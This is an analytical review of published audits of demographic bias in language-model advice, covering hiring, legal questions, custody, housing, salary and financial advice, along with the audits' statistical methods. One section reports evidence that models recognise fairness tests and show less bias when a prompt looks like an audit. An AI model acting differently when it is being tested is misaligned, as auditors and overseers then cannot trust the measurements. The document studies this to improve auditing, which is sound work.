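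How the models divided money also depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it did so only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate disparities. Some of the rise may be noise, though, because the measure leaves out the direction of each model's gap, as with the ambiguous police calls.

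*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another audit of decisions, found that the format mattered less. Chinese and White candidates led both when models compared résumés directly and when models scored and shortlisted them. Indian candidates came last in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring and shortlisting.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three closed ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each field, they paired each of 12 profiles from Morla and colleagues with each of the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated single applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four.

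The four applicants in the main ranking test had different qualifications, so that no single request looked like an audit. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. The models could also rank applicants equally, whereas Lukk had counted ties as invalid replies.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. None of the differences was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Their main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring changed between rating and ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

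That interval includes a reversal as large as the one Lukk found. As in Lukk's results, Black applicants scored higher than White applicants in some ratings, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.09. The interval for lending, 0.016 to 0.074, implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014 to count as significant on its own. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants.

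### Detection floors and equivalence tests

How much a null result means depends on how small a disparity the audit could have detected. The detection floor is usually defined as the smallest true disparity that an audit would have an 80 percent chance of detecting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as 2.8 times the standard error. For the 1,000 pairs in the worked example, the floor is about 2.7 points if the pairs are independent. Halving the floor would take four times as many pairs.

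Such a floor is high compared with the disparities that audits report. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looked for biases that models do not mention, found effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points, with a median of 3.1. The smallest effects came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections.

An equivalence test can show that a disparity is smaller than a margin the auditor sets beforehand, ideally the smallest disparity that would matter in practice. The auditor usually calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the disparity and checks whether all of it lies within the margin on both sides of zero. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −0.4 to 0.6 passes and an interval from −6 to 6.2 fails, although both include zero and so neither difference is statistically significant.

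Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, as their margins. The table compares Black and White applicants in hiring. The bound is the largest difference, in either direction, that the 90 percent interval includes.

| Outcome | Detection floor | Bound achieved | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Ranking, planned sample, in positions | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
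| Ranking, enlarged sample, in positions | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The planned ranking sample was far too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions. After seeing this, the researchers added 600 groups of four applicants to the original 150, which brought the bound within the margin. They disclosed the addition and kept it separate from the 36 planned comparisons, but the result is still somewhat weaker than one from a sample fixed in advance. They did not enlarge the samples for lending and triage, where the smallest detectable ranking differences were 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage, so the audit could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either field.

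The margins show whether Lukk's effects carried over to other fields, but not what size of difference would harm an applicant. An auditor of advice would need a margin based on the consequences, such as the number of valid wage claims that people might drop. Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a mistake, because any result fits within some margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins from its own data, so it describes them only as bounds on the effects its data rule out.

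### Planted disparities

An auditor can also add a disparity of known size and check whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings, expressing the sizes in standard deviations.

| Planted | Recovered | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

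The estimated disparities follow the sizes of the planted ones, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The disputed effects are about that small, so the equivalence tests are better evidence for the null result in hiring than the planted disparities are. Planting disparities in the rankings also tests only the analysis, not whether the models associated the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure.

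They also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. The differences were in the same direction as Lukk's, with Black claimants rated 0.193 points higher and Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may come from something about charity appeals or from forcing models to rank without ties, but the evidence is too weak to tell which.

### Order and wording

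In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so the data do not show which is larger, although the paper's title suggests that the construction of the audit matters more than bias.

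The effect of order may be stronger in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly chose options near the top as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were evenly spread. Renumbering the options in reverse indicated that most of the effect came from their order rather than their number labels. Balancing the order, as Rozado did, prevents a false disparity, but the variation caused by order still makes a real one harder to detect.

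Vohra and Ravikiran also tested two other wordings of the rating instructions for hiring, which at first seemed to create a large disparity. With one of them, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names 3.43. The cause was a mistake by the researchers, who had assigned names in a repeating pattern that gave some applications names from only certain groups.

As a result, Black names had been assigned to weaker applications. The same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording, when every application was tested with names from every group. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap fell to −0.01 points. They then reran the test using names from each group equally often on every application and again found almost no effect. Checking the average quality of each group's applications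 before reading the results would have caught the mistake.

### Models that recognise a fairness test

A model might answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test of bias. To check whether the models could tell they were being audited, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model requests it had received and asked what the requests were for. The model either chose from a list of possible answers or answered in its own words. The table gives the share of requests that the models described as a test of fairness or bias.

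| Request | From a list | In own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications except for a hobby or neighbourhood, names from one group | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| One application | about 50% | 0% |

The list biased the models' answers toward fairness tests. When the models chose from it, they labelled 74 percent of the varied applications from a single group as fairness tests, although these contained no racial comparison. The models' answers in their own words are more informative, and suggest that showing one person at a time, as most audits of advice do, conceals an audit well. Vohra and Ravikiran tested only names, so an explicit statement of the user's race might still reveal the purpose.

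The models gave equal ranks within every set of applications that were identical or differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. This weakens one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk found that models rarely split money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of need, and inferred that equal splitting was specific to race and gender. But the cause of need is a relevant difference, unlike a hobby, so the models may treat people alike whenever nothing relevant differs. A comparison in which every applicant ties can't distinguish this explanation from the models recognising the test.

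Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found more direct evidence that test-like prompts change measured bias. They gave six open models descriptions such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured the probability of "he", "she" or "they" as the next word. Adding an instruction or a mention of gender generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Mentioning gender also changes the question, since the model may treat it as a request to infer the person's gender.

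A simpler test in the same study avoids this problem. Gao and Kreiss put the words "Gender Bias Test:" before the questions of an existing benchmark without changing the questions themselves. They tested four sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, on two sets of questions. All eight bias scores moved closer to zero, and two changed sign. The largest model's score on one set fell from 0.80 to 0.19.

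A model could produce this shift without being aware of a test if it had learned from its training data that neutral pronouns usually follow text about gender bias. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models were aware of one. Either way, an auditor's score may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

An auditor can check whether a model is already treating the prompts as a test by adding a sentence that announces one. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers, which did not concern demographic groups. The announcement greatly reduced the bias. If the models had already been answering every prompt as a test, it should have made little difference. Running matched pairs with and without such a sentence would show whether the announcement also reduces a disparity in advice.

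Vohra and Ravikiran reran the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning enabled, which might have made the models more likely to notice a test. The share of requests that the models identified as fairness tests barely changed, from 64 to 62 percent, but the advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The drop is uncertain because the intervals for the two estimates, 0.012 to 0.138 and −0.071 to 0.088, overlap considerably. Still, the results of an audit run without reasoning may not apply to a product that uses it.

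### What a null result establishes

A finding of no significant disparity often means only that the audit was too small to detect one, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) argues about comparisons of accuracy. An auditor who reports a null result should therefore give the interval and the detection floor. An equivalence test can also rule out disparities above a stated size, but only under the conditions tested. Vohra and Ravikiran's test covered five models and 12 fictional profiles per field, using short prompts with names as the only identity cue. Since different cues can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, their result does not rule out a disparity for people who write in a dialect or state their race.

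A disparity below the floor can still affect many people. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of yes-or-no hiring decisions, the floor was 0.47 percentage points, so the audit would probably not have detected a true gap of 0.4 points. Across a million applications from the disfavoured group, that gap would mean 4,000 fewer interviews. For this reason, Morla and colleagues warn companies against citing a pass on their benchmark as clearance to deploy a model.

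## What audits of legal advice have found

Most of the evidence on legal advice comes from one set of 100 yes-or-no questions that Kearney and colleagues wrote and three later studies reused. Most audits of other legal tasks test decisions, such as sentencing.

### One hundred questions after real conversations

Kearney and colleagues used the 8,011 conversations in PRISM, between 1,396 people and 21 language models, as identity cues. They placed every conversation before every question. In a typical question, someone in Seattle asks whether a landlord can legally raise the rent without notice.

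For each of 100 legal questions, the researchers picked the US city for which the model was most uncertain between "Yes" and "No". They did this separately for Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), so the two models answered the same questions but sometimes about different cities.

The scoring key records which answer favours the user over the opposing party. That answer is "yes" when a worker asks whether they can refuse to let an employer track their phone, and "no" when a tenant in Birmingham, Alabama, asks whether a lease can make tenants give up the right to sue. The team designed the set so that "yes" and "no" were favourable equally often. Weeber and colleagues, who reused the questions, describe their outcome as the share of "yes" replies and equate it with advantageous legal advice. Unless they first reversed questions like the tenant's, their measure partly captures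 a tendency to answer "yes".

Kearney and colleagues read the probability of the favourable answer from each model and fitted a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form,

log odds of a favourable answer = average + group effect + other traits + conversation type + question effect + error.

Llama 3 gave more favourable legal answers to women and non-binary people than to men, but showed no significant disparity by ethnicity. Qwen3 gave more favourable answers to Black users than to White users, and less favourable answers to users of mixed ethnicity than to White users. It showed no significant disparity by gender.

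These disparities are small. The axis for ethnic disparities runs from −0.04 to 0.04 in log odds, and a shift of 0.04 turns a 50 percent chance into a 51 percent chance. The axis for gender runs from −0.1 to 0.1, which is at most about 2.5 percentage points either way. The models were also unusually uncertain about these questions, so the same shifts would change fewer answers to ordinary questions.

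The problem looks much bigger on the paper's other measure, the share of questions where a group's answers differed significantly from the reference group's. In some of the five domains studied, this share exceeded 50 percent for Black users or women. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so the differences are real, but with thousands of conversations per question, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

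Neplenbroek and colleagues later measured the size of the gaps, using 50 of the legal questions and three other open models. They recorded the model's reply instead of a probability. Where legal answers differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged 0.66 percentage points and never exceeded 1.30, which is less than one question in 50. In the domains with yes-or-no questions, the gap between two individual conversations could reach 50 points, so a user's own chat history could matter far more than their group.

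Llama 3 and Qwen3 also tended to favour different groups on legal questions. Kearney and colleagues correlated the two models' group effects across all the identities they tested, including age, religion and region of birth. The correlation was −0.52 for legal questions, so groups favoured by one model tended to do worse with the other. It was 0.68 for medical questions and 0.81 for political ones. Using different cities for the two models might explain some of the disagreement on law. But the medical questions also differed between the models, in wording and in how long the symptom had lasted, and the two models still favoured similar groups. The legal correlation is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the groups overlap. For example, one person can count as Black, as born in Africa and as living in Africa.

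The table gives the main results for all five domains. Where it names no model, the result applies to both.

| Domain | Compared with White users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Legal information | Qwen3: more favourable for Black users, less for mixed ethnicity | Llama 3: more favourable for women and non-binary users |
| Salary | Lower for non-White users, including mixed ethnicity | Llama 3: higher for women; Qwen3: higher for non-binary users |
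| Medical | Non-White users sent to a doctor more often, except mixed ethnicity, less often | Qwen3: non-binary users sent less often |
| Government benefits | Less consistent than the gender results | Women and non-binary users told less often that they qualify |
| Political facts | More liberal answers for Hispanic users, more conservative for Black users | More liberal answers for women and non-binary users |

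The largest average salary difference was just over $400. Older users received lower salary recommendations, more conservative answers on political facts and less advice to see a doctor. Each benefits question had two versions, one where the person qualified and one where they did not, but the main analysis combined them. It therefore can't show whether women missed out on benefits they were due or were less often told they qualified when they did not.

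Several features of the design limit these findings. Both models were open models, and chatbot users see only a reply, not the probabilities behind it. The jump from a PRISM conversation to a question about rent may be more abrupt than in ordinary use. The vast majority of Black participants in PRISM also came from Africa, so Qwen3's more favourable answers to Black users are mostly answers to Africans whose last message suddenly places them in a US city. They are little evidence of how the model treats Black Americans. Tonneau and colleagues used only US participants for their conversations, and in their audit the direction of GPT-5.2's racial disparity on legal questions depended on the cue.

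### Why legal questions are hard to audit

A lawyer would hesitate to answer many of these questions with one word. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held workshops in August 2023 where 20 legal experts, mostly from the United States, discussed how a chatbot should respond to realistic requests for legal help. The experts' concerns about chatbots also explain why legal advice is hard to audit.

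One concern was missing facts, as in the overtime question. The Oxford set also includes a question from someone in Austin, Texas, about whether an employer can legally fire them for taking medical leave. The federal law on medical leave covers private employers with at least 50 employees, and only workers who have been there for a year, but the question includes neither the company's size nor the worker's length of service.

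The experts also stressed that the law varies by place and changes over time. Laws on leases, privacy and crime differ between US states or cities, so an answer key for 100 questions in 60 cities takes a lot of checking. A team that repeats an audit a year later has to check every answer in the key again, because a different reply might reflect a change in the law.

Some legal questions have no settled answer even when the facts and jurisdiction are clear. The experts said that tax law often requires judgement calls from experienced lawyers. Outcomes can also depend on the judge. One attorney said that, before one religious federal judge, it helped defendants to be Christian and to open the sentencing hearing with a prayer. Good practical advice for that courtroom might therefore depend on the defendant's religion, even though the law is the same for everyone.

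Cheong and colleagues found that most of the experts wanted chatbots to give relevant legal information and avoid definitive judgements about the user's case. Many also wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. An audit that forces a "Yes" or "No" tests the kind of judgement most of the experts wanted chatbots to avoid. It would also miss differences in follow-up questions, such as a chatbot asking one user about their lease and another about their immigration status.

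A favourable legal answer that is wrong can do more damage than an unfavourable one. A tenant wrongly told that an eviction notice is invalid, for example, may ignore it. One expert pointed out that people can act on legal advice directly, for instance by filing a complaint or firing an employee, whereas medical treatment usually requires a professional. A doctor checked which medical answers should depend on the patient's identity, but Kearney and colleagues describe no similar check by a lawyer. Their results show who got more favourable legal answers, but not whether those people were better off.

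### A Czech divorce

A more detailed legal case leaves fewer gaps for a model to fill with assumptions. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed divorce case and asked four models what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent under Czech law. In the case, Adam and Eve live in Brno with a daughter and a son. Both parents work full-time. Adam earns 59,000 Czech crowns a month after tax and Eve earns 55,000. Eve took parental leave after both births. A second version changes only the parents' names, to Parent 1 and Parent 2.

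The researchers then gave one parent one of nine problems: depression, heroin use, heavy drinking, secret debts, gaming through the night, violence towards the children, violence towards the other parent, excessive control over the children's contacts, or moving the children to Prague without consent. They ran every combination 20 times, and 2,494 of the 2,880 runs produced a usable answer. Nobody in the case asks for advice, so this is closer to an audit of decisions than of advice, although the researchers chose the case because people going through a divorce might ask a chatbot such questions.

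The table gives the average percentage of time that each model proposed for the parent with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent 2 and Parent 1, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
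| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | −0.1 |

All four models proposed more time for Eve than for Adam, but Eve had spent years at home with the children, which could count in her favour whatever her gender. Comparing her share with Parent 2's in the version without names allows for this, and Llama's gap then disappears. (Harašta and colleagues write that Eve's share was above this neutral baseline for every model, but Llama's was slightly below it.) The comparison may also hide some bias, because the models could have guessed from the parental leave that Parent 2 was the mother.

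Claude Haiku has by far the largest gap, and most of it comes from four of the nine problems. The table also includes heroin use, where the gap is reversed.

| Problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards the children | 8.2 | 66.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Violence towards the other parent | 27.3 | 67.9 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Control over the children's contacts | 34.5 | 60.0 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
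| Moving the children to Prague | 29.1 | 70.0 | 34.4 | 65.0 |
| Heroin use | 19.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 10.0 |

On these figures, Haiku would leave children for two thirds of the time with a mother who bruises them every month. This might reflect an extreme bias in favour of mothers or a recording error. Each reply gave a share for both parents, and if the software sometimes credited Eve with Adam's share, the results would look much like this. Subtracting Eve's figures from 100 gives 32.1 for violence towards the other parent and 40.0 for control, close to the 30.0 and 38.4 for Parent 2. Eve's share for violence towards the children also varied far more between replies, with a standard deviation of 34 points compared with about 5 for the other three parents. The researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful replies, so it would probably take new runs to find out whether this was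 bias or an error.

With only 20 runs, a single odd reply can shift the average. GPT-5 nano gave Eve an average of 5.5 percent when she was violent towards the children, and gave Adam zero. Eve's average and standard deviation (22.35) fit one reply of 100 percent, one of 10 percent and 18 of zero.

Harašta and colleagues call their results exploratory and report no significance tests. All the runs describe one family, with Adam or Parent 1 always listed first, so they can't show how the models would treat divorcing parents in general.

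The right answer is also unclear. Czech custody law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5 percent of cases in 2024, down from 86.6 percent in 2012. A model that predicted what a court would do might therefore favour Eve, while one that applied only the text of the law would not. Since January 1, 2026, the law has no longer distinguished between sole, alternating and joint care, and judges decide each parent's share of care.

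### Debt claims checked against court files

The smallest disparities come from a tool that answers narrow questions about documents. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, in which the other side wins without a contest. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that helps staff of the Los Angeles Superior Court check whether the claims in these cases meet seven legal requirements, one of which is that the company suing filed its claim within four years of the last payment.

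The assistant, which runs on GPT-4.1, finds the relevant pages in the case file and extracts quotations or tables that bear on the requirement. Ordinary software then checks that each extract appears in the file and discards any that don't. The model uses the remaining extracts to judge whether the claim satisfies the requirement, and cites them in its explanation.

The researchers took 155 cases and replaced the defendant's name throughout each file with a name from each of eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, each female and male). The largest difference in average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points, between female and male names. Equivalence tests showed that all the differences tested were smaller than 2 points.

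Worledge and colleagues suggest that factual requirements and quoted evidence probably allow less bias than open-ended opinions do. That is plausible, since the date of a last payment does not depend on the debtor's name. But they did not test a version without quotations, so the questions alone may explain the result. The assistant was right 87 to 98 percent of the time on each requirement, and for two of the seven, human reviewers found no case that failed. A name can rarely change an answer that is almost always the same. Guey and colleagues, whose test involved no quotations, also found almost no disparity when police calls clearly described violence.

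The test also measured accuracy, not benefit, so it could have missed a difference in how often each group suffered the harmful error, a wrongly approved claim. It varied only names, not addresses or spending records. Running the same requirements with and without the quotation step, on cases with less clear evidence, would show whether quoting itself reduces a disparity.

Another advantage of quotations is that a person can check them. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster than those without it. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some. A tenant with no legal training might catch fewer.

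### Housing, employment, immigration and criminal matters

Of these four areas, only housing appears to have its own audit of advice, and that audit covers where to live, not tenants' rights. The Oxford questions cover landlords, employers and the police, but the studies that use them report results only for law as a whole. No published audit appears to cover advice to people facing deportation or criminal charges.

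Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) audited housing advice for racial steering, the practice of guiding home buyers towards different areas because of their race, which the US Fair Housing Act prohibits. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, they asked seven models to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer described as Black, Hispanic or White, or with no race given. Some prompts added preferences about budget, commuting or family life. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now old.

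The researchers measured whether a model recommended a zip code more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race. When buyers stated no preferences, at least one model showed this pattern for nearly every combination of race and city. Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that did so. The exception was Houston, where some models directed Black and Hispanic buyers away from areas where their own group was more common.

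These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers calculated each one separately. A model that recommended the same mostly White areas to everybody would still produce a positive correlation for White buyers. A direct comparison in Chicago is more convincing. When buyers gave the same family preferences, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet sent Black buyers to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, which often had lower incomes and fewer opportunities. They sent Hispanic and White buyers, and those with no stated race, mainly to the North Side. Samad and colleagues stated race explicitly, and the recommendations might differ if the model had to infer it.

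The work on immigration has tested decisions about whom to admit, which is a different task from telling an applicant which visa to seek. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose between the applicants in 10,000 random pairs. Both models gave the most weight to employment plans, as human participants had in an earlier experiment. Mao and Zhao also found stereotypes about nationality, and GPT-4 rejected nearly everyone who had previously entered the country without permission. Both models are now several generations old.

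The largest audit on criminal law, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), also tests decisions. The researchers started from 1,100 Chinese court judgments and changed one of 65 details at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age. They excluded cases where the detail could legitimately matter, such as occupation in a bribery case. They then compared the prison sentences that 16 models proposed and found bias in every model, most strongly for demographic details. Models whose sentences were closer to the real judges' tended to show more bias. The researchers measured accuracy by this closeness, so a model that had learned the judges' own biases would have scored as more accurate.

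## What audits of pay and money advice have found

Several audits have found that language models tell women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same qualifications, though a few found little difference or the reverse. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), which is based on 86,000 responses about job negotiations at Harvard and MIT.

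Their first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests for advice. In each, the candidate stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The prompts contained little else, because the researchers modelled them on how professionals in executive courses had used an AI negotiation coach. The recommended salary averaged $2,408 more for men (95 percent interval $2,097 to $2,720) and was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation. The interval is narrow partly because the 6,000 requests repeat the same 12 profiles, so it is little help in estimating the gap for a nurse or an electrician.

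The second experiment, which was preregistered, used first names and matching pronouns to signal gender, and all the names were associated with White people. Each of the four models answered 20,000 requests, and all four recommended higher amounts to men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594) and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915), with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The pooled gap was $5,820, but Claude accounts for about two thirds of it, and the other three models average roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the finding that all four models favoured men than on the average gap.

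The models also gave men and women different priorities. In the first experiment, 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. Mentions of standard items such as retirement benefits were split almost evenly. In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 terms of employment by importance. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, while stock options and relocation assistance ranked higher for men. The differences were significant for every term except wellness programs.

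A ranking exaggerates the number of separate differences, because moving parental leave up the list pushes something else down. But the differences aren't random. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver, and the terms linked to caregivers tended to rank higher for women (absolute correlation 0.71). Harm to women is harder to judge here than with a salary gap, since some candidates would gladly trade stock options for remote work. But the models set these priorities without any information about the candidate's family or wishes, and a woman who gets a sensible list can't know that a man would have got a different one.

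### Knowledge questions and a famous pair of salaries

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) had already found that older models recommended lower salaries to women, and compared this result with results on other tasks. In the first test, four models answered multiple-choice questions in the role of, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. Only five of 720 comparisons of accuracy were statistically significant, and chance alone could have produced up to 36. In the second test, a user gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the models treated men and women significantly differently, they accepted the woman's answer more often, including when it was wrong.

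The salary test produced much clearer differences. A user applying for a junior or senior "specialist" job in Denver, in one of five fields, asked for one dollar figure to open salary negotiations. Each model answered every prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons by sex, ethnicity and migrant status, 111 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Only 40 of the 400 compared men with women, so the often repeated figure of 28 percent (111 of 400) does not measure gender disparity.

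The researchers then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average figures. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. "Expatriate" and "refugee" also suggest different work histories, which could affect a model's pay figures.

Differences in design complicate the comparison with the knowledge test. Its multiple-choice prompts assigned an identity to the model, whereas the salary prompts assigned one to the user. Multiple-choice questions also have one right answer, while a job title as vague as "Specialist in Law" could fit a wide range of salaries.

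The best-known figures linked to this paper are not in its data. TNW (2025), a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man to ask for $400,000 when the prompts differed by only two letters. The screenshots of this advice came from Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the researchers. A blog post, Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, quotes the article identifying the model as ChatGPT's o3, which the paper did not test.

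Each of the two figures comes from a single reply, and salary suggestions vary between runs. A second attempt with o3 might have given a gap of $20,000, or a higher salary for the woman. The two figures show that such a gap can occur, but they aren't an estimate of the average gap in o3 or any other model.

### Large gaps and consistent gaps

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested advice about pay in the Indian technology sector across a much wider range of groups. Its 39,150 prompts are about what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what a freelancer should charge. Each prompt states one of 87 identities, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. The nine models tested include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Indian model Sarvam 105B.

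If two matched prompts produce the figures A and B, the gap between them is

|A − B| / [(A + B)/2] × 100.

The average gap was 20.2 percent, ranging from 8.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9 percent for Sarvam. The formula ignores direction, so the gap includes random variation and does not mean that disadvantaged groups got 20 percent less. The formula also inflates differences between small numbers. If a model predicts a 10 percent raise for one engineer and a 12 percent raise for another with the same salary, the formula gives a gap of 18 percent, although their new salaries would differ by less than 2 percent. Most of the models had their largest gaps when predicting raises.

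A second measure, Kendall's W, shows how consistently the same groups come out ahead. It is 0 when the order of the groups is unrelated from one prompt to the next and 1 when the order never changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most consistent order, with a W of 0.27 in English. The average correlation between two rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of rankings. For the 54 rankings behind each set of salary estimates, a W of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.26. The order was more consistent than chance for all nine models, but it still varied widely between prompts.

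Sarvam and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps between groups but ranked the groups least consistently, so much of their variation did not repeatedly favour the same groups. Opus had a moderate average gap of 12.0 percent but ranked the groups more consistently. A person from a group that Opus ranks low is therefore more likely to face the same disadvantage again, which the size of the gap alone does not show.

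Nair and colleagues also wrote every prompt in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. Switching from English to Hinglish raised DeepSeek's average gap from 26.7 to 38.7 percent and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 14.3 to 9.3 percent. Overall, the gap fell for five models, rose for three and barely changed for GPT-5.4. The ranking of groups was similar in both languages for urban and rural location, but less so for religion. An English-only audit could therefore misjudge the size of a disparity and which groups it affects. Each comparison was between prompts in the same language, so the results do not show whether people who write in Hinglish get lower figures than people who write in English.

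### Assumed wealth and worse advice

Audits of money advice have an extra complication because a model may first assume how much money the person has. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, by then an old model. The prompts described fictional Indians by gender, age, education and other traits, but did not state their finances. GPT-4o gave advice and estimated each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. Mahajan added the three amounts to get "total resources", a rough measure because it mixes a month's income with accumulated wealth.

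The table gives the average totals in thousands of rupees. The projected gains are the differences between the totals before and after.

| Prompts | Estimate | Women | Men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without district | Before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% |
| Without district | After advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% |
| Without district | Projected gain | 98.2 | 122.2 | 24% |
| With district | Before advice | 23.0 | 23.6 | 2.5% |
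| With district | After advice | 70.2 | 75.7 | 7.9% |
| With district | Projected gain | 47.2 | 52.1 | 10% |

The 46.8 percent gap after the advice mostly reflects the resources the model assumed men and women had at the start, rather than worse advice for women. Suppose a model assumes that a woman has 100,000 rupees and a man has 160,000, recommends the same fund to both, and projects growth of 10 percent. They end with 110,000 and 176,000, so the man is still 60 percent ahead although the advice was the same. In the prompts without a district, about four fifths of men's final lead in rupees was already there before the advice. Women's resources grew faster in percentage terms, by 59 percent compared with 46.

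The assumption can still harm a user, because a model that assumes a woman has little money may recommend a savings account when she could afford to invest. She can correct the assumption by stating her savings. If the model gave her worse advice than a man who stated the same savings, that would be a different fault, and stating her savings would not fix it.

The prompts that named a district come closer to isolating this second problem, because men and women started almost level and men's projected gain was still 10 percent larger. But this is a difference in forecasts, which could come from better advice to men or from more optimism about them. Mahajan used another language model to compare the texts and found that women more often got suggestions such as cautious saving and community support, while men got more about investing and entrepreneurship. Simple keyword counts showed little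 difference in topics.

Mahajan credits the district information with shrinking the starting gap from 60.1 to 2.5 percent, but the two sets of prompts also differed in age. Those without a district described people aged 18 to 70, while those with a district all used a single age. Because the gender gap grew with age, some of the drop may come from leaving out older people, for whom GPT-4o assumed far more wealth.

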